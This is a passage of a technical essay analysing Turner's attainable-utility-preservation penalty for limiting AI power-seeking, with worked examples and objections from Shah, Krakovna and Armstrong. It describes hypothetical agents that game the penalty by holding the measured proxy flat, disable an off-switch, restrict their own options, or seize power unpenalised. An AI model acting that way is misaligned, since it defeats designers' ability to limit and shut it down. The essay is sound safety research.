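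*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* criticises the original AUP for lacking a principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. The paper's rule raises λ after each bad outcome and lowers it after good ones. This is useful when people can survive the failures and learn from them, but it offers less protection against a catastrophe that happens only once.

### When the proxy stays flat

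Turner's condition requires the formula to give catastrophic plans a high penalty, but a capable agent has a reason to look for catastrophic plans that get a low one. The ability to achieve an auxiliary goal is only a proxy for power. Power is useful for the agent's primary goal, but the penalty covers only changes in its ability to achieve the auxiliary ones.

Survival, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on, is a natural choice of auxiliary goal because gaining resources or escaping shutdown usually makes an agent better able to survive. But a penalty on changes in attainable utility for survival can miss large gains in power. With γ at 0.9, this utility can never exceed 10, and it is already close to 10 if people have no plans to switch the agent off. The agent could then seize every factory in the country, and its attainable utility for paperclips might rise from 100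 to 100,000 while the penalty remained almost zero.

An agent could also keep the proxy constant on purpose. Turner imagined an agent that builds a machine to monitor its behaviour. The machine limits the agent to what it could have achieved before whenever it tries to pursue the auxiliary goal, but doesn't interfere when it pursues its primary goal. So the agent's measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goal doesn't change, however much power it gains.

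Adding more auxiliary goals makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Turner proved in 2018 that an agent can't change its attainable utility for one goal without changing it for at least one other. The proof covers every goal a computer could represent, and the other goal that changes may not be among the few the designer chose. This led Turner to drop the separate auxiliary goals and measure the agent's ability to achieve its primary goal instead.

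## Penalising gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal

Turner proposed the own-goal penalty in 2020. Under it, an agent still earns reward for its task, but loses some whenever an action makes it better able to earn that same reward later.

The proposal depends on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, and on the penalty outweighing what the agent would gain from power. The designer doesn't have to guess which auxiliary goals would be useful, because the formula uses only the agent's own goal.

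### Four changes to the formula

Turner began with the AUP formula for a single auxiliary goal and changed it one piece at a time. A small factory illustrates each change. Its robot can make 10 paperclips a day, or spend a day expanding the factory and make none that day but 100 a day from then on. Each paperclip is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. The factory, the later delivery van and all the sums based on them are illustrations, not Turner's own examples.

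Once the robot has expanded the factory, the factory is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Before that, it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, because V* is calculated assuming that the robot takes its best option, which is to expand at once. Idling for a day is worth 0.9 × 900 = 810, and working for a day is worth 10 + 810 = 820.

Turner's first change was to replace the auxiliary goal with the primary goal:

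penalty = λ × |Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, ∅)| / Q*(s, ∅)

where Q* is now the attainable utility for R, the agent's task reward. This blocks the trick in which an agent builds a machine to hold down its measured ability to survive while it pursues its real goal freely. If the agent held down its ability to earn R, it would be holding down the thing it wants. In the factory, expanding costs 90/810 of λ, or about 0.11λ.

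But working also costs 10/810 of λ, because Q* includes today's reward. The robot would pay a penalty for making paperclips, which is its job. Turner therefore removed immediate reward from the comparison. If V_a is the expected V* of the next state after action a, and V_∅ is the expected V* after one step of doing nothing, the penalty becomes

penalty = λ × |V_a − V_∅| / Q*(s, ∅)

The factory's prospects tomorrow are the same whether the robot works or idles today, so the robot is no longer penalised for ordinary work. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this approach is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe. If the robot could melt down the neighbours' cars and make 5,000 paperclips in one day, without changing what the factory can make afterwards, it would receive no penalty.

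The next change concerns the divisor, Q*(s, ∅), which grows as an agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty for each further gain shrinks. The penalty for a gain of 100 is 0.12λ if the agent's attainable utility after idling is 810, but only about 0.001λ if it is 81,000. Turner thought the penalty for a given gain should instead rise with the agent's power. He guessed that an agent could go from 50% to 90% of the most it could ever achieve by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power away from people. He also noted that a superintelligent agent's attainable utility may hardly change unless it is switched off. Even locking it in a box would make little difference if it expected to get out.

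He therefore divided by the cost of inaction, which is the amount the agent loses by idling for one step:

penalty = λ × |V_a − V_∅| / (V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅))

The factory robot loses 900 − 810 = 90 by idling, so the penalty for expanding is now 100/90 of λ, or about 1.11λ. The new divisor was also meant to help with shutdown, where the comparison with a single idle step had made the penalty for disabling an off-switch very small. Now even a tiny gain can bring a large penalty, because it is divided by the loss from one idle step, which is also tiny.

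Finally, Turner stopped penalising decreases. The agent already wants to earn R, so it has its own reason not to throw that ability away. Many cautious plans also leave it less able to earn R than the best plan would, and designers want it to be free to choose them. The complete formula is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(V_a − V_∅, 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅))

If doing nothing is already the best option, the divisor is zero, and Turner's rule is that the agent does nothing.

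A job that the agent can do only once shows most clearly why this last change is needed. Suppose a robot has a single order to fill, worth 10, and can fill it on any day. Filling the order lowers its prospects from 10 to 0, while idling for a day lowers them by only 1. If decreases counted, the penalty for filling the order would be 10λ.

| Version of the penalty | Work for a day | Expand the factory | Fill the single order |
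|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the primary goal | 0.012λ | 0.11λ | 0.11λ |
| Also ignores immediate reward | 0 | 0.12λ | 1.11λ |
| Also divides by the cost of inaction | 0 | 1.11λ | 10λ |
| Also counts only increases | 0 | 1.11λ | 0 |

The finished formula no longer penalises side effects as such. Breaking a vase on the way across a room doesn't make a robot better at crossing rooms, so it adds nothing to the robot's penalty. Turner accepted this because the conjecture is about power, and he wanted to prevent catastrophes, not every accident.

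### A ceiling on what the agent can get

An agent with this penalty maximises R_AUP, the task reward minus the penalty, rather than R alone. Its ability to earn R_AUP could therefore increase greatly while its ability to earn R stayed the same, in which case the penalty would again be measuring the wrong thing.

Turner answered that V* for R is never below V* for R_AUP in any state. Under any policy, the penalised reward at each step is the task reward minus a non-negative penalty, so the policy's penalised total can't exceed its task total. Its task total can't exceed V* for R, which is the highest total any policy can achieve. This includes the policy that is best under the penalty, whose penalised total is V* for R_AUP. So if V* for R stays low, V* for R_AUP must stay low too. The designer can calculate V* for R, at least in principle, because the designer knows R.

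The argument is correct, but the ceiling may be far above the value the agent can achieve under the penalty. Suppose λ is 1,000 in the factory. The robot's best plan under the penalty is to work forever, which is worth 100, while V* for R is 900. If the robot found a way to expand without incurring the penalty, its expected value could rise ninefold before reaching the ceiling. Turner mentioned in a footnote that an agent's penalised value could still rise in this way, though he didn't think it was a serious problem.

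The ceiling is so high because V* already includes the expansion that the robot hasn't carried out. Rohin Shah based a broader objection on this feature of optimal agents.

### One penalty weight for two jobs

In the factory, the complete formula can do what Turner intended. If the robot expands, it gets 900 minus a penalty of 1.11λ. If it works forever, it gets 100 with no penalty. It therefore expands unless λ is above 720. With λ at 1,000, it makes its 10 paperclips a day and leaves the factory as it is.

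Now consider a robot with a delivery van. It spends one day loading the van, which earns nothing, and delivers the goods the next day, which earns 10. Then it starts again. It has no way to expand, and nobody would say that a loaded van makes it dangerous. But a robot with a loaded van is closer to its next reward, so loading raises its attainable utility:

| | Expanding the factory | Loading the van |
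|---|---|---|
| V* before | 900 | 47.4 |
| V* after | 1,000 | 52.6 |
| Increase | 100 | 5.3 |
| Cost of idling for a day | 90 | 4.7 |
| Penalty | 1.11λ | 1.11λ |
| The robot does it only if | λ is below 720 | λ is below 8.1 |

The limit of 8.1 comes from comparing the penalty with the value of the delivery, which is 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the day the robot loads the van. Delivering the goods incurs no penalty, since it lowers the robot's prospects.

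No single value of λ suits both jobs. The factory stays small only if λ is above 720, and the van makes its deliveries only if λ is below 8.1. Between those values, the factory expands and the van never leaves the depot. Lowering λ slowly from a high value until the agent becomes useful doesn't help if the agent has to do both kinds of work, because it starts expanding the factory long before it starts making deliveries.

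The penalties are equal because the size of the increase in the agent's prospects cancels out. Whenever the agent's best action earns no extra immediate reward, the agent would lose exactly γ times that increase by idling. Dividing the increase by this loss always gives 1/γ, which is 1.11 here and about 1.004 at the default γ of 0.996 in the 2019 experiments. An agent that loads a van and an agent that prepares to seize a continent would therefore receive the same penalty for each such step.

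The old divisor has the same effect in these two cases, giving a penalty of about 0.12λ in each. With no divisor, the penalties would be 100λ for the factory robot and 5.3λ for the delivery robot, and the conflict would shrink but remain. The factory robot would refrain from expanding only if λ were above 8, and the delivery robot would work only if λ were below about 1.7. This is partly because the measured increase understates what the factory robot gains by expanding. Expanding is worth 800 more than working forever, but V* rises by only 100.

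A reader of Turner's proposal noticed another problem with dividing by what the agent loses through inaction. When the agent could do something very valuable, it loses a lot by idling, so the divisor is large and the penalty for gaining power is small. In the factory example, setting λ to 1,000 normally prevents expansion. But suppose a customer offers 300 for a rush order that would take the whole day, and the offer expires that night. Idling now loses 300 instead of 90, so the penalty for expanding drops from 1,111 to 333. The robot expands, because ignoring the customer and expanding is worth 900 − 333 = 567, while filling the order and then working forever is worth 300 + 0.9 × 100 = 390.

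The reader's own example was an agent that gives up its chance to colonise distant galaxies in order to gain total control over the Milky Way. Turner replied that limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 might avoid the problem, and that experiments could help check for such incentives. But limiting the range is not enough by itself. If the factory's designer divides every reward and λ by 300, all the rewards fall between 0 and 1 and the robot still ignores the customer.

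### Paying for each step

Another reader raised a more basic version of the van's problem. Like nearly all real tasks, making a paperclip takes more than a single movement. An AI rewarded for paperclips must first start moving its arm towards the wire, which earns no reward but brings it closer to making one.

Designers can work around this by rewarding useful steps along the way, which is called reward shaping. In the delivery example, suppose the designer gives a reward of 5 for loading and 5 for delivering, instead of 10 for delivering. The robot's attainable utility is then 50 whether the van is full or empty, so loading no longer raises it and the penalty disappears.

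However, the designers have to know in advance which steps are useful. The reader imagined an AI that thinks of a new kind of paperclip machine. Building it would take many steps that nobody had thought to reward, and the AI would receive a penalty for each. An agent that takes only the steps its designers thought of will do roughly what a person would have done, which removes much of the reason for using a very capable AI.

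Turner didn't think that imitating people was the right comparison, but he accepted much of the criticism. He said he was dissatisfied with the formula partly because it penalises an agent for moving towards its objective. He had intended to let an agent carry out plans with the resources it already has, and to penalise it heavily only for gaining more. In 2020 he had given a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, penalising gains in an agent's own attainable utility was better than penalising gains for other goals. He later came to think an own-goal penalty was worse than penalising the average gain over many goals, though he still hoped somebody would find a good way to write one.

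In the van example, a loaded van helps the robot deliver those goods, but it does little for most other goals and gets in the way of some. A large sum of money or many copies of itself would help with nearly all goals. An average over many goals would therefore separate these two kinds of gain better than the primary goal does, but it would also bring back the loopholes that led Turner to abandon auxiliary goals.

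Power can also mean what one agent can do to another. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this idea to agents that work in teams. At every step, one of its methods calculates how much reward an agent would lose if a teammate turned hostile for that step, and subtracts a penalty for this from the agent's task reward. If the agent expects a reward of 10 when its teammate behaves as usual and 4 when the teammate does as much harm as it can in that step, the teammate's power over it is 6. Loading a van would not increase this figure unless it gave the teammate something to sabotage.

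But the method penalises an agent for being vulnerable to others, rather than for gaining power. An agent could avoid the penalty by making sure that nobody, including the people in charge, could hurt its prospects. Calculating the penalty also requires a simulator that the researchers can reset, so that they can try the hostile action and the usual one from the same moment.

### The off-switch test

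Turner reported only one test of the complete formula. It used Correction, the off-switch gridworld from the 2019 experiments by Turner and colleagues. The agent can reach its goal, which is worth 1, before the shutdown only by disabling the switch. The best result is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and never finish its task.

With the earlier formula, which used auxiliary goals and compared each action with a single step of inaction, the agent disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. With the own-goal penalty, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. Above that value, the agent accepted shutdown even though the new formula didn't use the longer model-based comparison that AUP had needed to pass the test in 2019.

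The two thresholds have different causes. Under the earlier formula, disabling the switch incurred almost no penalty. The agent stopped pursuing the goal above λ = 1 because reaching it ended the level, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The resulting penalty of about λ cancelled the reward of 1. The own-goal penalty for reaching the goal is zero, since finishing the level lowers the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. Turner explained that the penalty comes from the steps the agent takes on the way there.

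That explanation makes the result less impressive than it looks. The van example suggests that each step towards a distant reward incurs a penalty of about λ, even if the step has nothing to do with an off-switch. Eight such steps would incur a penalty of about 8λ, which equals the reward of 1 when λ is 0.125. If these penalties explain the result, the agent would also not walk to an equally distant goal in a world with no off-switch. Testing the agent on a version of the level without the switch could show whether they do, but Turner did not report such a test.

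Comparing 0.125 with 1 is also not straightforward, because the formulas divide by different quantities, so the same λ doesn't mean the same degree of caution. It would be more useful to know whether some value of λ lets an agent do its job and still accept shutdown, but Correction can't show this because an agent there can't do both.

The level has only about 19 states, with no resources to gather and no rivals to overcome, so the only power the agent can gain is a few more steps of running time. Turner called the result a sanity check, and left open whether the formula would produce the mild behaviour he wanted in richer worlds. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner presented the versions of AUP that use auxiliary goals, and said he had no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

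Turner and colleagues ran a related trial in SafeLife, the much larger game in which they had tested AUP with a learned auxiliary goal. At a reviewer's suggestion, they used the primary reward as the auxiliary one. The agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as an agent with no penalty. Its ability to score points didn't vary with the damage it did to the green patterns, which fits the theory because the patterns are worth nothing to the task. The trial measured accidental damage and used the original kind of penalty, so it gives no evidence about whether the finished formula limits power. But it suggests that designers who want to protect the vase as well would need a second penalty.

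### What a limited agent could do

In describing what such agents could be used for, Turner assumes that the penalty on power works as intended, whatever its final formula. An agent asked to make paperclips should then make modest improvements to how it produces them, rather than build lots of factories, copy itself or do nothing. He thought such agents could compete with unrestricted ones on jobs of limited scope, such as putting apples on plates, construction work and perhaps answering questions, but not on many other jobs.

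He gave two reasons to expect useful work from an agent whose goal is slightly wrong. The reward function still contains some information about what people want, so a paperclip agent will at least make paperclips. And because the agent hasn't gained power over people, they can still switch it off, which gives it a reason to behave in ways they approve of.

Both reasons apply to an agent with modest means. An agent that already controls a power grid or a laboratory can do great harm without gaining anything more. One reader described an AI that releases self-replicating machines to make a pile of paperclips without designing a way to stop them. A penalty based on many goals would probably register the loss when the machines consumed the world. The own-goal penalty might not, if the agent had first put a barrier around its paperclip factory. Designers would therefore have to limit what they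 give the agent at the start as well as what it acquires later.

The penalty also rules out some of the most ambitious uses of AI. Some people might want a single trusted system to secure the future, for instance by stopping anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. Turner pointed out that this takes power, since the system would have to find such projects and be strong enough to shut them down. He concluded that it makes little sense to speak of a "low-impact singleton", because an agent that avoids gaining control will never become a singleton.

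The limit applies to good goals as much as to bad ones. Suppose the factory is instead a clinic, which can either treat 10 patients a day or spend a day expanding and then treat 100 a day. If each treatment is worth 1 point, every number in the calculation stays the same, including the penalty of 1.11λ. The formula contains no information about whether R is a good goal, and it was designed to work without any. A designer could lower λ for an agent whose goal seems trustworthy, but the penalty is supposed to reduce reliance on that kind of judgement.

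Under this penalty, a well-meaning agent does less good than it could have done with more power. Turner accepted this drawback because nobody can yet tell reliably which agents are well-meaning. If a clinic's robot does want what people want, people can still approve the expansion and build it themselves, which takes longer but leaves the decision with them. The drawback is much more serious in an emergency, when only an agent that gathers resources quickly could prevent a disaster.

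The penalty doesn't directly limit the power of the people who use the agent, so a company or government could gain a great deal of power from agents that gain none themselves. A reader asked about an AI that invents a much better solar cell, making its owner richer and more powerful at other people's expense. Turner answered that even an ideal version of the penalty would not directly count the user's gains, and that any indirect effect on them would depend on the details.

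### Pressure to loosen the limit

A developer who uses the penalty gets worse performance from the agent. In the factory, an agent with λ above 720 makes 10 paperclips a day, while a rival's unrestricted agent makes 100. Turner agreed with a reader that competition would push developers to allow their agents more impact than is safe, because he expected penalties of this kind to reduce performance substantially. Turner and colleagues similarly warned in the SafeLife paper that developers may have an incentive to "cut corners" on safety if the penalty reduces performance.

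Penalised agents sometimes earned higher rewards in SafeLife, but this is only slightly reassuring because they were still learning. A penalty can't improve the performance of an agent that already follows the best policy for its task, and usually worsens it. This loss in performance is therefore likely to matter most for very capable agents, whose power is also the most dangerous.

In his thesis, Turner describes a laboratory that has built a breakthrough system its safety experts don't think is safe to deploy. Their worries seem hypothetical next to the certain rewards of releasing it, and if this laboratory holds back, the next one may not. The same reasoning applies to a system that is safe only at a high λ. Its developer can compete without abandoning the safeguard, just by lowering λ, and outsiders may have no way to see the change. If the factory's λ were 730, a cut of less than 2%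 would raise its output tenfold.

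## Can the penalty be written down for a utility maximiser?

Pressure to lower λ matters only if some value of λ makes the agent both safe and useful. In 2020, Krakovna and Shah argued with Turner about whether the own-goal penalty could ever do this. Shah also doubted that the instruction behind the formula, "pursue this goal without becoming better able to pursue it", means anything to an agent that plans ahead.

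### Whose ability the penalty measures

Krakovna objected that the penalty measures the wrong agent's attainable utility. Turner explains impact as a change in someone's ability to get what they want, so people who worry about an AI's impact should care about their own attainable utility. The own-goal penalty instead uses the AI's attainable utility and the AI's reward function, which must differ from what people want, since otherwise the penalty would be unnecessary. Krakovna thought a random auxiliary goal would do better because it has a decent chance of covering outcomes that matter to people.

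Shah then said Turner would need to show why limiting how well an AI can pursue one goal would keep people able to pursue a different one, which is what the designer wants. Turner answered that power connects the two. If the catastrophic convergence conjecture holds, an AI that gains no power leaves people about as able to get what they want as they were before. Shah agreed that keeping an AI's power low would probably work, but he didn't believe that the own-goal penalty keeps it low unless the designer sets λ so high that the AI does nothing.

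In Krakovna's example of the biology laboratory, an AI earns its reward by designing new viruses. The formula would not penalise it for carelessly letting one escape, but would penalise it for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at its task. The penalty on reading is a separate problem from the accident, since it discourages learning that the designers would probably want.

### Optimising without becoming better able to optimise

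Shah's main argument was about what the words mean. Optimising for something over time means acting so that there will be as much of it as possible, and becoming better able to optimise for it means acting now so that later actions can produce more of it. Nearly everything a planner does is preparation of this kind. Shah argued that if the designer forbids preparation, the agent can only take actions that bring immediate reward. He thought such a greedy agent would be too limited to be useful.

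Turner answered with a factory manager. An owner can tell the manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, and add that the manager will lose the job if the owner finds any increase in production capacity or any upgraded machines. The manager can still plan, for instance by foreseeing problems and preventing them. Turner then listed three plans that he thought anyone could tell apart:

| Plan | Paperclips made each day | Paperclips the agent could make each day |
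|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 10 | 10 |
| Take over the planet, but leave its paperclip conglomerate unused | 10 | Millions |
| Take over the planet and use the conglomerate | Millions | Millions |

Shah replied that he understood the owner's instruction only because it named particular things, such as upgrading machines, and even then he was unsure what it covered. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, buy a new factory, make the workers stay longer, or switch to a steel source that reduces the defect rate. He also raised the possibility that the manager might use propaganda to persuade other people to hand over their paperclips. He found "curing cancer" harder still, because he couldn't say what it would mean to work towards a cure without becoming better able to find one. Turner called these good questions and put off a full answer.

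Turner's formula answers the question about repairs, but badly. A factory that makes 10 paperclips a day and can't expand is worth 100 when γ is 0.9. If its machine breaks and a repair takes a day, the broken factory is worth 90. The repair raises this to 100, and the robot would lose 9 by idling, so the penalty is 10/9 of λ, or about 1.11λ. The robot in the earlier example received exactly the same penalty for expanding its factory tenfold, yet an owner who banned new capacity would hardly object to a repair.

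The manager example shows that people can follow such an instruction, but they rely on a lot of shared knowledge about what an owner would mind. Impact measures were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### Why counting paperclips is not enough

The first two plans in the table produce the same paperclips on the same days, so any utility function that depends only on paperclips gives both plans the same value. A function that peaks at 10 paperclips a day would rule out making millions, but it would still give the same value to having an unused world-spanning conglomerate as to having none.

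A little uncertainty can make the agent prefer the conglomerate to the ordinary factory. Suppose the factory has a 1% chance of failing to produce its 10 paperclips, and controlling the world would cut that chance to 0.1%. An agent that cares only about making 10 paperclips would then prefer to take over the planet first. This is the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem again, since the agent gathers power to make a modest result more certain.

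Turner's first two plans produce the same thing but differ in what the agent could do, and V* is a natural way to express that difference. It is hard to subtract some function of V* and still leave the agent with a reason to work.

### What the penalty adds up to

Start with the simplest own-goal penalty, which charges the agent for Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, ∅), the amount by which an action beats inaction. Since Q*(s, ∅) is the same whichever action the agent takes, the charge is always largest for the best action. For a single decision with no penalty afterwards, the agent's score is

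Q*(s, a) − λ[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, ∅)] = λQ*(s, ∅) + (1 − λ)Q*(s, a)

If λ is below 1, the score is highest for the action that an agent without a penalty would choose. If λ is above 1, no action that beats inaction can win. In the factory that can expand, the numbers are:

| Action | Q* | Gain over idling | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 810 | 0 | 810 | 810 |
| Work | 820 | 10 | 815 | 800 |
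| Expand | 900 | 90 | 855 | 720 |

The robot either expands or idles, and never works without expanding. Krakovna feared this result when she wrote, crediting Shah, that weighing the task reward against a penalty made from the same reward would produce an agent that either does nothing or just optimises. This worry is slightly too strong if the robot incurs the penalty again every day, because it then works without expanding for a narrow range of λ, between about 0.90 and 1.

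Turner's finished formula widens the gap by exempting immediate reward from the penalty, so the penalty doesn't limit how much the factory robot works. This supports Shah's reading, because the change exempts nothing else. The delivery robot earns nothing on the day it loads its van, so the exemption doesn't apply to that work.

A more natural-looking penalty has no effect on behaviour at all. Suppose the designer charges the agent for the change in its attainable utility from one step to the next, discounts the later value by γ, and lets the charge become a refund when the value falls:

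penalty = λ × [γV*(s′) − V*(s)]

where s is the present state and s′ the next one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied terms of this form. They wanted to know when designers can add hints to a reward function to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. They proved that it is always safe to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. Here the potential is −λV*.

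The proof works by cancellation. Over a whole run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted penalties are

λ × {[γV*(s₁) − V*(s₀)] + γ[γV*(s₂) − V*(s₁)] + γ²[γV*(s₃) − V*(s₂)] + …}

Each later V* appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times with the same weight. Only −λV*(s₀) is left, and the agent can't change the state it starts in. The factory robot therefore collects the same total refund whether it seeks power or not:

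| | Work every day | Expand, then work |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the first day | −90λ | 0 |
| Penalty on each later day | −90λ | −100λ |
| Discounted total | −900λ | −900λ |

Expanding remains better by 800 even if λ is a million. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added term may change which policy is best. People who train robots want to avoid such changes, but a safety penalty has to cause one. Turner's penalty must therefore get its effect from the ways it differs from this form.

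The inaction baseline is one of these departures. Turner compares the state after an action with the state after idling, rather than with the present state adjusted for discounting. If nothing moves while the agent idles, and the designer leaves out Turner's divisor, the signed penalty is

λ[V*(s′) − V*(s)] = λ[γV*(s′) − V*(s)] + λ(1 − γ)V*(s′)

The first term on the right cancels over a run, leaving λ(1 − γ)V*(s′), a penalty at every step for being in a state with good prospects. For the factory robot, this penalty is 90λ a day before it expands and 100λ a day afterwards. With discounting, the extra 10λ a day adds up to 100λ, which matches the one-off penalty for expanding.

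Shah reached the same result for worlds in which reward depends only on the state. He concluded that the formula keeps the agent away from states in proportion to how good they are for its goal, whether or not they involve power over anyone. He thought the formula was closer in spirit to methods that give up full maximisation, which he preferred because they are simpler.

The other departure is to count only increases, which has a drawback as well as a benefit. If decreases were rewarded at the same rate, the delivery robot would lose 5.3λ when it loaded the van and regain 5.3λ when it delivered the goods. Discounting makes the reward slightly smaller than the penalty, so each round trip would lose about 0.5λ overall. The van would run for any λ below about 17, and the factory would stay small for any λ above 8, so a λ of 10 would suit both jobs.

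But refunds also reward sabotage. At a λ of 10, a robot that wrecked its own factory would lose prospects worth 900 and get a refund of 9,000, while ordinary work is worth only 100. If the penalty counts only increases in power, sabotage earns no refund, but neither does the van, which then runs only when λ is below about 1.7.

The divisor, which scales the penalty by the loss from inaction, again leaves the agent with a blunt choice between optimising and doing nothing. When reward depends only on the state, every step of the optimal policy incurs a penalty of λ/γ, however much power the step brings. Shah wrote that these penalties add up to minus infinity, so that no agent would ever follow the optimal policy, but he left out the discount factor. With discounting, the total penalty is λ/[γ(1 − γ)], or about 11λ when γ is 0.9. A weaker version of his conclusion still holds. If rewards lie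 between 0 and 1, any λ above γ makes the optimal policy worse than doing nothing, even if that policy is harmless.

### An optimal agent is never surprised

Another of Shah's objections applies to any formula based on changes in the agent's own expectations. In Turner's theory, an event has an impact on someone when it changes how much they expect to be able to get. A perfect planner in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, already knows everything that will happen. It expects to follow the best available plan, does so, and gets what it expected. Its expectations never change, so by this definition nothing it does has an impact on it.

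The equation for optimal behaviour shows this directly. If a is the best action in state s and leads to s′, then

V*(s) = R(s, a) + γV*(s′)

The factory robot values the small factory at 900 because it already intends to expand it. The expanded factory will be worth 1,000 a day later, and 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. An onlooker would see the robot increase its output tenfold, but in the robot's own valuation, the factory's value rises from 900 to 1,000 only because the reward is a day closer.

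Turner agreed, and added that chance doesn't change the argument. If an optimal agent faces a coin toss that will leave it with prospects worth 200 or nothing, it values its position at 100 beforehand. The toss will change that value, but the average change is zero. He said that the agent's power doesn't change on average either, since in a sense the agent had it all along and onlookers only come to realise it. This made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formula for "don't gain power". He suspected that people use a rough rule of thumb when they judge that someone else has gained power.

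Shah identified two ways Turner's formulas try to get around the problem. The first uses auxiliary goals, which work because the agent isn't following the best policy for them, so its prospects of achieving them change as it acts. He liked this method and thought it tracked power well except in strange cases or when an agent was trying to game it. The second compares the agent's actual expectations with those of a less intelligent planner, such as one that idles for a while before acting well. Shah thought that without auxiliary goals, only the second method is left, and that it makes little use of what the agent understands about the world.

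Turner suggested a different kind of weaker planner. He thought the everyday idea of power refers to opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. By that standard, an agent that gains a lot of money has gained power, even if it always knew it would.

Suppose the designer values the factory by what a dull manager could do with it, running the existing machines and never thinking of expanding. Expansion then raises the value from 100 to 1,000 instead of from 900 to 1,000. If the same manager knows how to load and drive a van, loading still raises the van's value by only about 11%. This measure separates the two jobs far better than V* does. But it would miss any advantage that the manager couldn't see how to use, such as an algorithm that only the AI understands, and a very capable AI might gain most of its power from such advantages.

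Shah also worried that if designers may assume an AI will be penalised correctly for whatever people would call a gain in power, they could equally assume it will be rewarded correctly for being nice or for doing what people mean. He conceded that there was more hope of defining power without mentioning people, but thought his original objection would then apply. Turner later clarified that he was defending only the idea that such a penalty would prevent catastrophe. He thought this gave only mild support to any particular formula for a superintelligent agent.

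These arguments concern perfect planners, and Shah noted that nobody will build one. A real system revises its estimates as it learns, so a penalty on revisions would sometimes apply. But the penalty would depend on how far events differed from the system's predictions, so a system that gained power exactly as planned would incur only a small penalty.

### Penalties that depend on what the agent can do

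Stuart Armstrong also found that these penalties can make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that what it now wants for a later choice differs from what it will want when the choice arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* warns that some preference structures can lead people into a series of decisions that serve their own lasting concerns very badly. Armstrong added that an outsider can exploit a time-inconsistent agent by repeatedly taking reward from it and giving nothing in return.

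He showed the problem in a small gridworld. A robot earns a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button. The designer's only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, which would be worth p. The robot receives a penalty whenever it moves closer to or further from the red button, because either move changes how soon it could get there. The penalty for moving from n steps away to m steps away is p|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

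The robot starts 7 steps from the red button. A short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 steps of the red one. A long route takes 46 steps and stays further away. Armstrong then let the robot block itself, at no cost in time, from moving south for more than 30 turns. It can't reach the red button without moving south, so walking past the button no longer changes how soon it could get there. The robot pays once for blocking itself and then takes the short route without further penalty. With γ at 0.8, r at 4, p at 1 and a block of 40 turns, his formulas give:

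| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Long route | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block movement south, then take the short route | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The robot gives up the option of visiting the red button only because the penalty depends on whether it could. It was never going to visit the button, so it isn't avoiding temptation, as people sometimes do when they restrict themselves. With the same rewards and a γ above about 0.91, the incentive disappears because the short route alone is better than the block.

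The calculation uses the stepwise baseline, but Armstrong found the same kind of incentive with the other two common baselines, the starting state and a world where the agent never acted. Under both, the robot is penalised for being closer to the red button than it was at the start, so it benefits from making sure it could never reach the button in fewer than 7 turns. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that such incentives are sometimes welcome. An agent that has to become more capable to finish its task might give up some utility to keep the gain narrow, which is what its designers would want.

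In a later post, Armstrong considered two possible causes of the inconsistency: the baseline, which resets at every step, and the optimisation inside the penalty, which measures how well the agent could do if it acted as well as possible. He concluded that the optimisation is the cause. A penalty that depends only on the previous and present states is an ordinary reward function, even with a stepwise baseline, and the agent has no reason to restrict its own future actions. A penalty that also depends on which actions are available gives the agent a reason to change which ones are available.

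He admitted that this explanation depends partly on how a modeller describes the world. Instead of saying that the robot has lost the action "go south", the modeller can say that it is in a state where going south does nothing. Under that description the robot is consistent, but its behaviour is the same. In a summary of the work, Shah made the related point that if the environment includes the block, the penalty becomes a reward for being blocked, which no designer intended.

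V* also assumes the agent acts as well as possible later, so replacing auxiliary goals with the primary goal doesn't remove the dependence. Armstrong's general objection to AUP is that the measure fails if an agent can restrict its own future actions, because the agent can then change the quantity meant to limit it. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do this.

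Turner and Armstrong drew opposite lessons from past failures. Turner recalled that critics had declared AUP doomed several times, and that a change to the design had solved the problem each time. Armstrong replied that people had also announced several impact measures that would work, and he had found a way to break every one. Neither record settles the matter, because each fix also shows that the design had a fault. But none of Turner's changes resolved Armstrong's objection, and Turner accepted this as some evidence that it was harder than the others.

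### What a utility function can represent

Despite these objections, a utility maximiser could behave as Turner wants if its utility can depend on its whole history, meaning everything it does and observes, rather than on the number of paperclips alone.

The proof is almost trivial. For any behaviour, such as running the factory without gaining capacity, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always does what that behaviour requires, and 0 to every other history. An agent that maximises this utility will behave as required. The agent will also distinguish between Turner's first two plans, because only one of their histories contains a takeover.

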